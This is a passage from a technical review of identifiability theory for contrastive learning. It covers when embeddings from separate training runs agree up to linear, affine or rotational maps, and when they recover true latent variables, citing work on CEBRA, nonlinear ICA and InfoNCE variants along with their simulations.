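Proposition 4 derives agreement between runs from the rank condition. Write $h'$ and $k'$ for the second run's maps. Both runs have the same mixed derivatives, so with equal temperatures

$$J_h(u)^\top J_k(v) = J_{h'}(u)^\top J_{k'}(v) .$$

If the Jacobians are square and invertible, we can rearrange this to

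$$J_{k'}(v)\, J_k(v)^{-1} = \big(J_{h'}(u)^\top\big)^{-1} J_h(u)^\top .$$

The left side does not depend on $u$ and the right side does not depend on $v$, so both sides equal a constant matrix $B$. Hence $J_{k'} = B J_k$, and in the same way $J_{h'} = A J_h$ with $A = (B^\top)^{-1}$. Integrating gives

$$h'(u) = A\,h(u) + \alpha, \qquad k'(v) = B\,k(v) + \beta .$$

Schneider and colleagues leave out the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and state that the maps are linear. Their argument, which uses only derivatives, shows that the maps are affine.

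In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, 0) to the reference embedding (3, 1) in run 1 changes its first score difference from 3 to 4. This would change the probabilities, so $\alpha$ must be zero. Adding (5, 5) to every sample embedding raises all scores for that reference by 20, but the free offset absorbs the change, so $\beta$ can be anything. Nielsen and colleagues also show by algebra that the references' encoder is determined up to a linear map and the samples' encoder only up to an affine one. Roeder and colleagues had claimed a linear map for both. Their proof for the samples' encoder adds a constant coordinate and later deletes its row and column, which also deletes the shift.

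Unlike Roeder and colleagues' theorem, Proposition 4 allows the two runs to use different datasets, as long as the latent variables have the same distributions. If two animals had the same latent variables but their neurons mixed them differently, optimal embeddings of the two recordings would still match up to an affine map. The proposition uses latent variables only to specify which data points correspond.

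The argument inverts the Jacobians, so the embedding must have exactly as many coordinates as there are latent variables. The inversion also rules out CEBRA's usual encoder, whose outputs have length one. These outputs can move along the sphere but not towards or away from its centre, so the Jacobian never has full rank $M$. For this encoder, a simpler argument gives a stronger result.

### A shared encoder with outputs of length one

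Suppose that references and samples share one encoder, that its outputs have length one, and that both runs use the same temperature. At the optimum, the two runs' scores for a pair of data points differ only by an offset that depends on the reference. Multiplying by the temperature gives

$$f(x)^\top f(y) - f'(x)^\top f'(y) = c(x) .$$

When $y$ is $x$ itself, or a data point arbitrarily close to it, each dot product is the squared length of an embedding, which is 1, so $c(x) = 0$. The two runs therefore have the same Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of embeddings.

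Equal Gram matrices imply that the embeddings differ only by a rotation or reflection. Take any weighted sum of run 1's embeddings. Its squared length is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i w_i f(x_i) \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, f(x_i)^\top f(x_j),$$

which depends only on the weights and the dot products, so the same weighted sum in run 2 has the same length. This means that sending each $f(x_i)$ to $f'(x_i)$, and sums to the corresponding sums, defines a linear map without contradictions. That map preserves all lengths, so it is a rotation or reflection $Q$, with $f'(x) = Q f(x)$. The proof does not need the diversity condition, because a shared encoder cannot vary in a direction for references and stay constant in it for samples.

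This result is stricter than the general theorem. If the embeddings span all their dimensions and the best-fitting matrix between two such runs stretches one direction twice as much as another, the runs cannot both be optimal at the same temperature, even if the matrix fits perfectly.

The temperatures have to be equal. For example, on the circular track with log density $10\cos(v-u)$ plus a constant, and with an encoder that has three outputs, the circle $(\cos u, \sin u, 0)$ is optimal at a temperature of 0.1. At 0.05, one optimum is a smaller circle of radius 0.71, raised to a height of 0.71 so that it still lies on the sphere. Mapping the large circle to the small one requires a shift, because a matrix alone would keep opposite points on opposite sides of the origin. A matrix is enough to map the small circle to the large one.

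If the outputs can have any length, the offset $c(x)$ need not be zero. But it must be the same for all data points, because the dot products are symmetric in $x$ and $y$. A constant offset cancels from the squared distance $f(x)^\top f(x) + f(y)^\top f(y) - 2 f(x)^\top f(y)$, so the two runs have the same distances between points and differ by a rigid map.

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for models with separate image and text encoders whose outputs have length one. If two models have the same image–text dot products on a small but sufficiently varied set of examples, a single rotation or reflection relates both their image embeddings and their text embeddings. This fits the general theorem, where one encoder changes by $A$ and the other by the inverse transpose of $A$, because these matrices are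 equal when $A$ is a rotation or reflection. The paper also finds that the relation holds approximately between independently trained models after subtracting the mean embedding. A map fitted only to image embeddings also aligned the text embeddings.

A change to the loss can remove even the rotation between runs. Zhang and colleagues add a learned weight for each coordinate to the spectral contrastive loss and require the coordinates to be uncorrelated. If the top singular values are all different and each run's coordinates are sorted by weight, two optimal runs can differ only in the signs of their coordinates.

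### Distances instead of dot products

Proposition 5 covers the case where the sample and the reference share an encoder and similarity is negative distance. At the optimum, the distance between the two embeddings in one run differs from that in the other by an offset that depends only on the reference. When the sample equals the reference, both distances are zero, so the offset is zero. The map from one run's embeddings to the other's therefore preserves every distance.

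Schneider and colleagues then use the Mazur–Ulam theorem, by which a distance-preserving map from one normed space onto another is affine. With Euclidean distance, for example, the midpoint of two points is the only point that lies at half their distance from each, so a map that preserves distances must send midpoints to midpoints, and this keeps straight lines straight. They state in Proposition 5 that the map is linear, but the theorem shows only that it is affine. A constant shift can't be ruled out, because adding the same vector to every point in an embedding changes no distances.

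Mazur–Ulam applies to maps between whole spaces, but an embedding may be a ring, which does not contain the midpoints between its points. For some distances, a map between such partial sets can preserve every distance without being affine. City-block distance, for example, adds up the horizontal and vertical steps between two points. By this measure, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are exactly as far apart as (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2), but no affine map takes the first three to the second three, because only the first three lie on a line.

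With Euclidean distance, the Gram matrix argument applies to a set of any shape, because the distances determine all the dot products if we measure positions from any fixed data point. The two runs then differ by a rotation or reflection plus a shift. The same reasoning covers negative squared distance, the option CEBRA offers, although Proposition 5 is stated only for norms.

### Early experiments

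Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on several kinds of model, including language models from the GPT-2 family. In the simplest demonstration, they trained two word-embedding models, each with two outputs, on a large collection of text. They then used regression to fit a linear map from one run's embedding to the other's, as CEBRA's consistency score does. After this mapping, plots of the two embeddings lined up closely.

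They also ran a simulation designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, divided them radially into 18 classes and added 20 input dimensions of pure noise. An embedding with two coordinates needs only three classes. They trained one network on these classes and used its predictions as the true labels, so that another network with the same architecture could represent those labels exactly. They then trained two new networks from random weights.

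Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the networks by finding directions in the two embeddings along which the data points' positions correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the embeddings perfectly. It reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps, and plotting matched coordinates against each other gave a nearly straight line, so ordinary training can get close to the theorem's prediction in an easy case. The simulation does not test the diversity condition, because it has no comparison run with too few classes to meet that condition.

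The next experiment used a contrastive loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The model received a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same image among patches from the other images in a batch of 256. Each encoder had three 256-unit layers and 64 outputs, so the diversity condition required 65 samples, fewer than a batch contained. The average correlation between pairs of independently trained models rose during training. It also increased with more training data and as Roeder and colleagues widened the layers from 64 to 8,192 units. They averaged over five pairs of models for the data and width comparisons.

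One would expect these trends if more data, more training and larger networks bring runs closer to the optimum. But they are weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knew the optimal scores or whether the encoders could represent them. Wider networks might also agree more for other reasons, such as starting out more alike. The theorem does not imply a gradual improvement either, since it requires exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar embeddings.

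Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck*, later trained pairs of larger image networks with a contrastive loss in which positives share a class label. The CCA correlation between the two networks rose as the embeddings of each class shrank towards a single point. This rise would be expected even without the theorem. Once each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has become a single point, each network's embeddings form a set of ten points, and an affine map can carry one set onto the other as long as no point in either set lies in the flat subspace spanned by the other nine. Near-perfect agreement at that stage shows that both networks separated the classes, but it is weak evidence that they arranged them in the same way.

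## When the embedding also matches the true latent variables

Two optimal runs agree because they minimise the same loss on the same data, regardless of how the data were generated. A run also matches the true latent variables only if those variables, or simple functions of them, are an optimal embedding. Whether they are depends on how the latent variables are distributed and how they differ between a reference and its positives.

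### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latent variables are statistically independent. If the mixing function is linear and at most one latent variable is Gaussian, this assumption is enough to recover the latent variables up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear and the data points are independent draws, with no time order or labels.

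As Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recount, for any two variables there is a function of both that is independent of the first. One such function is the conditional percentile

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

For example, height and weight are strongly related, but height is independent of a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so they could be taken for the two latent variables behind the data. Weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight could also be taken for the latent variables.

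Knowing the distribution of the latent variables is not enough to identify them. Suppose they are two independent standard Gaussians, and we rotate each point about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. The density depends only on that distance, so the new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians. But the rotation turns straight lines through the origin into spirals, and we cannot tell from the data which coordinates are the original ones.

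### Time segments as labels

Time can supply the missing information. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and train a classifier to predict which segment a data point came from. The classifier's last hidden layer is the encoder $f$. They assume that the latent variables $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are independent of each other and that their density in segment $m$ has the form

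$$\log p_m(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i(m)\, T(u_i) - \log Z(m).$$

The function $T$ is called a sufficient statistic because only its weight $\lambda_i(m)$ differs between segments. For a Gaussian signal whose mean stays at zero while its variance changes, $T(u_i) = u_i^2$.

If we fix the score of segment 1 at zero and all segments are equally long, the optimal classifier's score for segment $m$ is the logarithm of $p_m/p_1$. The mixing function cancels from this ratio, as it does for InfoNCE, which leaves

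$$w_m^\top f(x) + b_m = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big[\lambda_i(m) - \lambda_i(1)\big]\, T(u_i) + \text{const}_m .$$

Each segment gives one linear equation. If the encoder has $d$ outputs and the weights $\lambda_i$ vary between segments in $d$ independent ways, we can solve the equations and get

$$T(u) = A f(x) + b$$

with an invertible matrix $A$. The algebra is the same as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, except that the true statistics $T(u)$ take the place of the second run.

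The embedding therefore matches the sufficient statistics, which need not match the latent variables. If $T(u_i) = u_i^2$, the values 2 and −2 have the same embedding. For a latent variable distributed symmetrically around zero, $u_i$ and $u_i^2$ are uncorrelated. The best affine readout of the latent variable from the embedding then has an $R^2$ of 0, even though the embeddings from two optimal runs would predict each other perfectly.

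Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign of $u_i$ is recoverable in principle, because the points in data space where $u_i = 0$ form a surface that separates the two signs. They warn that recovering it may be very hard in practice. In their simulation with 20 latent variables, they compared the recovered signals with $|u_i|$, the sufficient statistic in that case, rather than $u_i$. The match improved with more segments and got worse with more layers in the mixing network.

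### Other auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and colleagues replace the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable $a$, such as the time, the previous data point or a class label. The latent variables must be independent of each other once $a$ is known. The model is trained to distinguish real pairs $(x, a)$ from pairs in which $a$ has been shuffled.

Suppose each latent variable's density given $a$ belongs to an exponential family with $r$ sufficient statistics:

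$$p(u_i \mid a) = \frac{Q_i(u_i)}{Z_i(a)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{r} T_{ij}(u_i)\, \lambda_{ij}(a)\Big].$$

If $dr + 1$ values of $a$ change the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ in enough independent ways, an optimal encoder with $dr$ outputs gives all the sufficient statistics up to an affine map. Whether a linear readout can then recover the latent variables depends on what $a$ changes. For a Gaussian latent variable $u$, there are three cases:

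| What the auxiliary variable changes | Sufficient statistics | Best affine readout of $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | $u$ | Exact |
| Variance only, with mean zero | $u^2$ | $R^2$ of 0 |
| Mean and variance | $u$ and $u^2$ | Exact, but the encoder needs two outputs per latent variable |

For more complex densities, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that an invertible encoder can separate the latent variables with no linear mixing left. This requires a learned scoring function for each coordinate and at least $2d+1$ sufficiently different values of $a$. Each latent variable may still be transformed by its own invertible function, like the rat's position that came out squared in the earlier example.

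Not every variable correlated with the data can serve as the auxiliary variable $a$. If $a$ were the sum $u_1 + u_2$, then given $a$, the value of $u_1$ would determine $u_2$, so the two would not be conditionally independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly warn about any $a$ computed from the data point itself.

### Matching the similarity measure to the positives

CEBRA normally uses a fixed similarity measure, such as the dot product, and one encoder for both references and samples. The theorem that fits this set-up is in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues). It allows dependent latent variables but makes stronger assumptions about the positives.

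For latent variables on a sphere, the assumptions are:

- The mixing function is injective, meaning that it never maps two latent values to the same data point.
- The latent variables have a uniform marginal distribution, so they are spread evenly over the sphere.
- Positives follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the reference, with log density $\kappa u^\top v$ plus a constant.

The encoder's outputs must lie on a sphere of the same dimension, and the encoder must be flexible enough to reach the optimum with unlimited negatives. Let $h(u)$ be the embedding of the data point with latent variables $u$. Since the negatives are uniform, the log density ratio is $\kappa u^\top v$ plus a constant, and the optimal scores satisfy

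$$\frac{h(u)^\top h(v)}{\tau} = \kappa\, u^\top v + C(u).$$

At a temperature of $1/\kappa$, setting $v = u$ again shows that the offset is zero, so

$$h(u)^\top h(v) = u^\top v .$$

The embedding has the same dot products, and so the same distances, as the true latent variables. By the Gram matrix argument that applies to two runs with a shared encoder, $h$ is a rotation or reflection. (Zimmermann and colleagues reach the same equation by rewriting the loss as a cross-entropy between the true and the implied distribution of positives. They let the encoder learn the radius of its output sphere, so the temperature need not be exactly right.)

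This proof requires a uniform marginal. Suppose latent values are ten times as dense in one region as elsewhere, but the distribution of positives stays the same. Negatives from that region are then ten times as common, which lowers the optimal scores of samples there by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The offset cannot absorb this change because the change depends on the sample.

A second version of the theorem covers flat space. It assumes that the latent variables are uniform in a convex region, such as a box, and that the log density of the positives falls in proportion to a distance or, for Gaussian steps, a squared distance. If the loss uses the same distance or squared distance, $h$ preserves distances and must be affine. Some distances, such as city-block distance, restrict $h$ further. City-block distance rules out most rotations, because rotating the point (1, 0) by 45° changes its distance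 from the origin from 1 to 1.41. The remaining maps reorder the coordinates, flip their signs and rescale them.

### Simulations with the assumptions met and broken

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten latent variables and a random mixing network with three hidden layers. They regressed the true latent variables on the embedding and averaged the $R^2$ over five seeds.

| Distribution of latent variables | Positives | What breaks the assumptions | $R^2$ |
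|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 1$ | Nothing | 99.4% |
| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | Model assumes $\kappa = 1$ | 99.9% |
| Uniform on a sphere | Laplace | Shape of positives | 99.9% |
| Uniform in a box | Gaussian | Encoder outputs unbounded | 99.6% |
| Gaussian, projected to a sphere | Laplace | Marginal and shape of positives | 99.0% |
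| Gaussian in unbounded space | Gaussian | Marginal and unbounded space | 98.8% |
| Laplace in unbounded space | Gaussian | Marginal and unbounded space | 98.1% |

Regressing the latent variables on the raw data gave an $R^2$ between 62% and 68%, so an $R^2$ of 60% would not be evidence of recovery in this set-up. An encoder trained with the true latent variables as targets reached about 99.7%.

Breaking the assumptions made little difference to the scores, and the case that met them all did not score highest. The theorem gives conditions that guarantee exact recovery at the optimum, but an encoder can come close when they don't hold. These simulations break the assumptions fairly mildly, though, because every latent variable varies between a reference and its positives, and all vary to a similar extent.

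Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the latent variables more and more around one point. $R^2$ stayed high until the variables' marginal distribution was narrower than the distribution of positives around a reference, then fell sharply because positives had become hard to distinguish from negatives.

Recovering each latent variable in its own coordinate was much less robust. The score here is the average correlation after matching each latent variable to one embedding coordinate. When the latent variables lay in a box and positive pairs differed by Gaussian noise, the score was 99.8% if the encoder's outputs were also confined to a box, but only 58% if they were unbounded. The raw data scored 47%. The Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so without a box to fix the axes, the embedding can be a rotated version of the latent variables.

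### Unevenly distributed latent variables

Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, remove the need for a uniform marginal. They assume that the density of positives is

$$p(v \mid u) = \frac{Q(v)}{Z(u)}\, e^{-d(u, v)},$$

where $Q$ makes some latent values more common than others among positives. If the marginal density is $p(v)$, the log density ratio is $-d(u,v) + \log Q(v) - \log p(v)$, plus a term that depends only on the reference. A small extra network can learn the part that depends only on the sample, which leaves the encoder to match the distance $d$. Matthes and colleagues prove that the optimal embedding is then affine in the latent variables, as long as these fill an open, connected region. The form of $d$ must still be known.

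Standard InfoNCE has no extra network, so its guarantee requires $Q = p$. This can fail even in a simple time series. Suppose a latent variable has a standard Gaussian distribution, and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise. The log density ratio is

$$-2.37\,(u - v)^2 + 0.24\, v^2 ,$$

plus a term in $u$. A loss based on squared distance can match the first term with the true latent variable as the embedding, but not the second. The second term is fairly small near the mean, where most of the data are. At $v = 2$, it adds about 0.95 to the score.

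The extra network made little difference in simulations. With correlated latent variables in a box and an uneven $Q$, InfoNCE reached an average correlation of 99.9% with the network and 99.8% without it. But when Matthes and colleagues split the latent space into disconnected blocks, which their theorem does not cover, InfoNCE's average correlation fell to 82% in one setting, while the older NCE loss stayed at 97%.

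All the losses also did worse with more latent variables and with positives very close to their references. Matthes and colleagues suggest a numerical reason for the trouble with close positives. With ten latent variables between 0 and 1 and $d(u,v) = \sum_i (|u_i - v_i|/0.1)^3$, the largest distance is 10,000, and a computer rounds $e^{-10{,}000}$ to zero. A time interval that is too short can therefore hurt recovery, and so can one that is too long, because it makes positives resemble negatives.

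### CEBRA's propositions on recovery

Schneider and colleagues adapt these theorems to CEBRA in their supplementary notes. Proposition 6 covers the discovery-driven mode, in which time alone determines the positives. It shows that the embedding is an affine function of the latent variables if the mixing function is injective, the marginal is uniform, and the log density of steps between time points matches the similarity measure. In this mode the recording determines how the latent variables move, so researchers cannot choose the distribution of positives. Without access to the latent variables, they also cannot directly check whether that distribution meets the assumption.

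Proposition 7 covers the hypothesis-driven mode. The data are a function of an observed label $c$ and other, unobserved latent variables. Researchers choose positives by the label alone. The log density of the positive distribution must match the similarity measure, and the label must be uniformly distributed. The optimal embedding is then an affine function of $c$ alone.

The assumptions are easier to meet here because researchers can measure the label's distribution and resample the data to make it uniform. But the theorem is less informative, because it guarantees that the embedding recovers a label the researchers already know, such as a rat's position on a track. A clean map of the track shows that position can be decoded from the neural activity, but it is not evidence that the activity itself has that geometry. Also, a position on a straight track does not lie on a sphere, so the proposition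 covers it only if the loss uses a distance instead of the dot product.

Proposition 8 allows separate encoders for references and samples. With $h$ and $k$ as the maps from latent variables to the two embeddings, the assumption is that

$$J_h(u)^\top J_k(v) = \tau L$$

for a constant matrix $L$ of full rank $d$. This holds for Gaussian steps, including steps with a constant drift $\mu$. The drift only adds $2\mu^\top v$ to the term in $v$ that an extra output of the sample encoder already has to represent.

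Schneider and colleagues conclude that $d$ coordinates of each embedding are affine in the latent variables and that the reference encoder's remaining coordinates are constant. The second part does not follow. With one latent variable and a temperature of 1, take

$$h(u) = (u, \sin u, 0), \qquad k(v) = (v, 0, v^3).$$

Their dot product is $uv$, as required, but the second coordinate of $h$ is not constant. What does follow is that a linear readout recovers the latent variables. Fixing any sample $v_0$ and integrating over $u$ gives

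$$J_k(v_0)^\top h(u) = \tau L^\top u + \text{const}.$$

With spare outputs, another run could have $\cos 3u$ where this one has $\sin u$. The latent variable could still be read perfectly from both embeddings, but no linear map would turn one into the other, so the cross-run $R^2$ would be below 1. This cannot happen if the runs also meet the diversity condition, which rules out unused directions.

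### CEBRA's synthetic benchmark

Schneider and colleagues also compared CEBRA with other methods on their synthetic data, which have 15,000 data points from 100 artificial neurons. In these data, a label $c$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and the latent variables are Gaussian around $(c, 2\sin c)$. The latent variables therefore cluster along a sine wave, so their marginal distribution is not uniform.

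The reconstruction score is the $R^2$ of a linear regression from the embedding to the true latent variables. Over 100 runs per method, CEBRA trained with the label scored significantly higher than the general-purpose methods t-SNE and UMAP, and significantly higher than pi-VAE, a generative model that also uses labels.

However, a high score should be compared with the score that the label alone would give. The variance of the latent variables around the curve averages about 0.41 in the first coordinate and 0.19 in the second, compared with 3.29 and 2 along the curve. An embedding that contained only $c$ and $\sin c$ would therefore score about 0.90. Only the part of a score above this level shows that the embedding recovered anything beyond the label.

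The benchmark also does not meet the assumptions of Propositions 6 and 7. The marginal distribution of the latent variables is uneven, the label is not an exact function of the data, and one latent value can produce many data points because the spike counts are noisy. A good score therefore suggests robustness, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations, but does not confirm the theorem.

### Latent variables that vary unequally

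In real positive pairs, some latent variables may change much more than others. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, study this case with latent variables on a sphere and positives distributed as

$$p(v \mid u) \propto e^{-(v-u)^\top \Lambda (v-u)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix. A large entry means that the corresponding latent variable stays close to its value in the reference.

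They gave five of ten latent variables an entry of 5 in $\Lambda$ and varied the entry for the other five. Standard InfoNCE recovered the more stable variables but not the more variable ones, for which $R^2$ was near 0. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, has a separate learned weight for each coordinate and recovered both groups. They prove that its optimal embedding matches the latent variables up to rotations and reflections within groups that have equal entries in $\Lambda$. On generated images of handwritten digits, with ten different entries between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE reached an $R^2$ of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

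Some contrastive losses can handle unequal variation. If the loss uses squared distance and the outputs can have any length, an encoder can stretch each latent variable by the square root of its entry in $\Lambda$. The distances then match exactly, and the embedding is still linear in the latent variables. An encoder whose outputs have length one, such as CEBRA's usual encoder, cannot do this freely because stretching would move points off the sphere.

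The repair worked less well when positives were cropped or recoloured copies of images. Rusak and colleagues could not measure the true latent variables of photographs, so they tested whether a linear readout could tell which alterations an image had undergone. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on this test rose from 58% with InfoNCE to 81% with AnInfoNCE, where guessing gives 50%. But accuracy at recognising objects fell from 91% to 88% on CIFAR-10, and from 68% to 59% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Keeping more of the latent variables does not necessarily make an embedding more useful for a given task.

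Causal 3DIdent, a set of computer-generated images with ten known latent variables, allows a direct test:

| How positives arise | Loss | Linear $R^2$ | Nonlinear $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | InfoNCE | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Altered images | AnInfoNCE | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Sampling the latent variables | InfoNCE | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Sampling the latent variables | AnInfoNCE | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The nonlinear column uses a flexible regression instead of a linear one. In the last row, the embedding contained nearly all the information about the latent variables, but mostly not in a linear form. A low linear $R^2$ therefore does not prove that the information is missing. For altered images, Rusak and colleagues suspect that the problem is the distribution of positives. When they examined altered digits in the latent space of a generative model, this distribution did not match the assumed one and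 sometimes had two peaks.

### Latent variables that positives always share

A more severe case arises when some latent variables do not change at all between a reference and its positives. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study this case with the requirement that every region where latent values occur be reachable as a positive from almost every reference. They call this a diversity condition, but unlike Roeder and colleagues' condition of the same name, it concerns which positives can occur, so "full support" is a clearer name. The von Mises–Fisher distribution meets it automatically because its density is positive on the whole sphere.

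Suppose instead that positives share some coordinates with the reference exactly, while negatives come from the whole sphere. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that neither the true latent variables nor any rotation or reflection of them is then an optimal embedding. Their proof shrinks the coordinates that differ between positives by a small amount and rescales each point to length one. This brings positives closer together, which lowers the loss in proportion to the shrinkage. It also spreads the points less evenly, which raises the loss, but only in proportion to the square of the shrinkage. A small enough shrinkage therefore lowers the loss overall.

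The test used a sphere with three coordinates and five mixing functions, with five runs per function. In the restricted condition, positives always had the same first coordinate as the reference. The table gives the mean $R^2$ with the true latent variables.

| Mixing function | Full support | First coordinate shared | Shared, negatives restricted too | Shared, encoder built to undo the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
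| None (data are the latent variables) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Piecewise rotations | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the encoder received the true latent variables as input, but a linear readout of the trained embedding recovered almost nothing about them, and little even of the shared coordinate. This may be because the loss falls when the embedding depends only on the shared coordinate, which makes all positives coincide, and winds that coordinate around the sphere, which spreads the points out. The spiral result is less clear because its standard deviation across runs was 0.33.

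Restricting the negatives to points with the same value of the shared coordinate makes the true latent variables optimal again, but other embeddings are optimal too. The loss then never compares points with different values of that coordinate, so it does not constrain how their embeddings are arranged relative to each other. This explains why the scores in the fourth column improve only to about 0.6.

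The last column shows that the architecture can make up for what the loss leaves undetermined. However, these encoders were structured to invert a known mixing function, and for real recordings that function is unknown. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also compared three architectures on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network, whose structure suits images best, had the highest accuracy with every set of image alterations, and its lead over a plain network grew when they left out cropping. This fits their account, but CIFAR-10's true latent variables are unknown, so the experiment measures how useful the embeddings are for classification, not whether they match those variables.

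## How close to the optimum the runs must be

No training run reaches the exact optimum. A run's loss exceeds the minimum by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of positives and the one its scores imply, so a run whose loss is close to the minimum implies nearly the right probabilities. But Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the embeddings of two such runs need not be nearly linear maps of each other.

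### Nearly equal probabilities, unrelated embeddings

Their theorem covers the models of Roeder and colleagues, which have one encoder for inputs and one vector for each of finitely many labels. If the embedding has $M \ge 2$ coordinates and there are at least $M+1$ labels, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there are two models with an average KL divergence below $\epsilon$ but embeddings that are far from linearly related.

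A small version of the construction has four labels, A, B, C and D, whose vectors have length $\rho$ and point east, north, west and south. Each input belongs to one label, and its embedding has length 1 and points roughly along that label's vector, so the embeddings form four clusters. To get the second model, we swap the vectors of C and D and move their clusters with them.

For an input at the centre of cluster A, model 1 gives labels A, B, C and D scores of $\rho$, 0, $-\rho$ and 0, and model 2 gives them $\rho$, 0, 0 and $-\rho$. With $\rho = 3$, both models assign A a probability of 91%. Model 1 assigns 0.2% to C and 4.5% to D, model 2 does the reverse, and the KL divergence is 0.13. With $\rho = 10$, both models assign A 99.99% and the divergence falls to 0.0005, even though their ratios of C to D now differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The divergence falls because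 it multiplies each difference in log probability by the label's probability, and the probabilities of C and D shrink much faster than those differences grow.

The embeddings do not change with $\rho$. In model 1, the midpoint between clusters A and C is also the midpoint between B and D. In model 2 these midpoints differ, so no affine map takes one arrangement onto the other. If the clusters are tight and equally common, the best linear map has an $R^2$ of 0.5, because it fits one diagonal direction perfectly and the other not at all.

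Nielsen and colleagues simulated a stronger version, with label vectors spread evenly around a circle and a permutation that left almost no linear relation:

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If every input has exactly one correct label, the classification loss of both models also goes to zero as $\rho$ grows. No finite model reaches zero loss, so the exact theorem never applies, and models with unrelated embeddings can get arbitrarily close to zero loss.

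The rearrangement is harder when the data are continuous. Inputs on either side of the border between clusters B and C have almost the same embedding in model 1 but are far apart in model 2. Nielsen and colleagues note that at least one of the two encoders must then be discontinuous, unless one of them gives different inputs the same embedding. Neural networks are normally continuous. They can rearrange clusters separated by gaps, but where the data run smoothly from one cluster into the next, their embeddings would have to change very steeply across the border.

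### Trained networks

To see whether ordinary training produces such permutations, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. Images of each class formed a cluster. The clusters for cars and trucks were neighbours in all ten runs, as were those for cats and dogs. The clusters for aeroplanes and birds were neighbours in only five runs, and in four others the frog cluster lay between them. Swapping similar classes would presumably reduce accuracy, while dissimilar ones can go in several places equally well.

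In one pair of runs, the truck cluster lay between cars and ships in the first and between cars and horses in the second. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This pair illustrates the permutation mechanism, but the runs' probabilities were not nearly equal. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, more than in the first row of the table above. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and neither run had a loss close to zero. Still, the pair shows that equal losses are poor evidence of equal probabilities, let alone equal embeddings.

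A second experiment varied the width of the network. The data were 20,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and each class was a pair of opposite slices of the plane. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, using 20 seeds per width, and kept the runs with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar embeddings, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. Roeder and colleagues found the same trend on image patches. Discarding inaccurate runs is unlikely to explain the trend here, since it removed mostly narrow networks and probably made the remaining narrow ones look more alike. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of width from that of a better fit.

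### A distance that counts unlikely labels

The proof of linear identifiability suggests a better measure than KL divergence. It uses $M$ log odds to determine the embedding through $M$ linear equations, and each equation counts equally, however improbable its label. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a log-likelihood variance distance, which gives unlikely labels the same weight as likely ones.

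To calculate it, choose a reference label $y_0$. For every other label $y$, let $s_y$ be the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log odds $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$. The main term is the largest value over labels of

$$\mathrm{SD}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{s_y} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{s'_y}\right],$$

where the primes mark the second model. The distance also includes the same comparison for the reference label's log probability, and versions of both with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. Two further terms compare the standard deviations themselves. They make the measure a proper metric, and in the experiments they have a weight of only $10^{-5}$.

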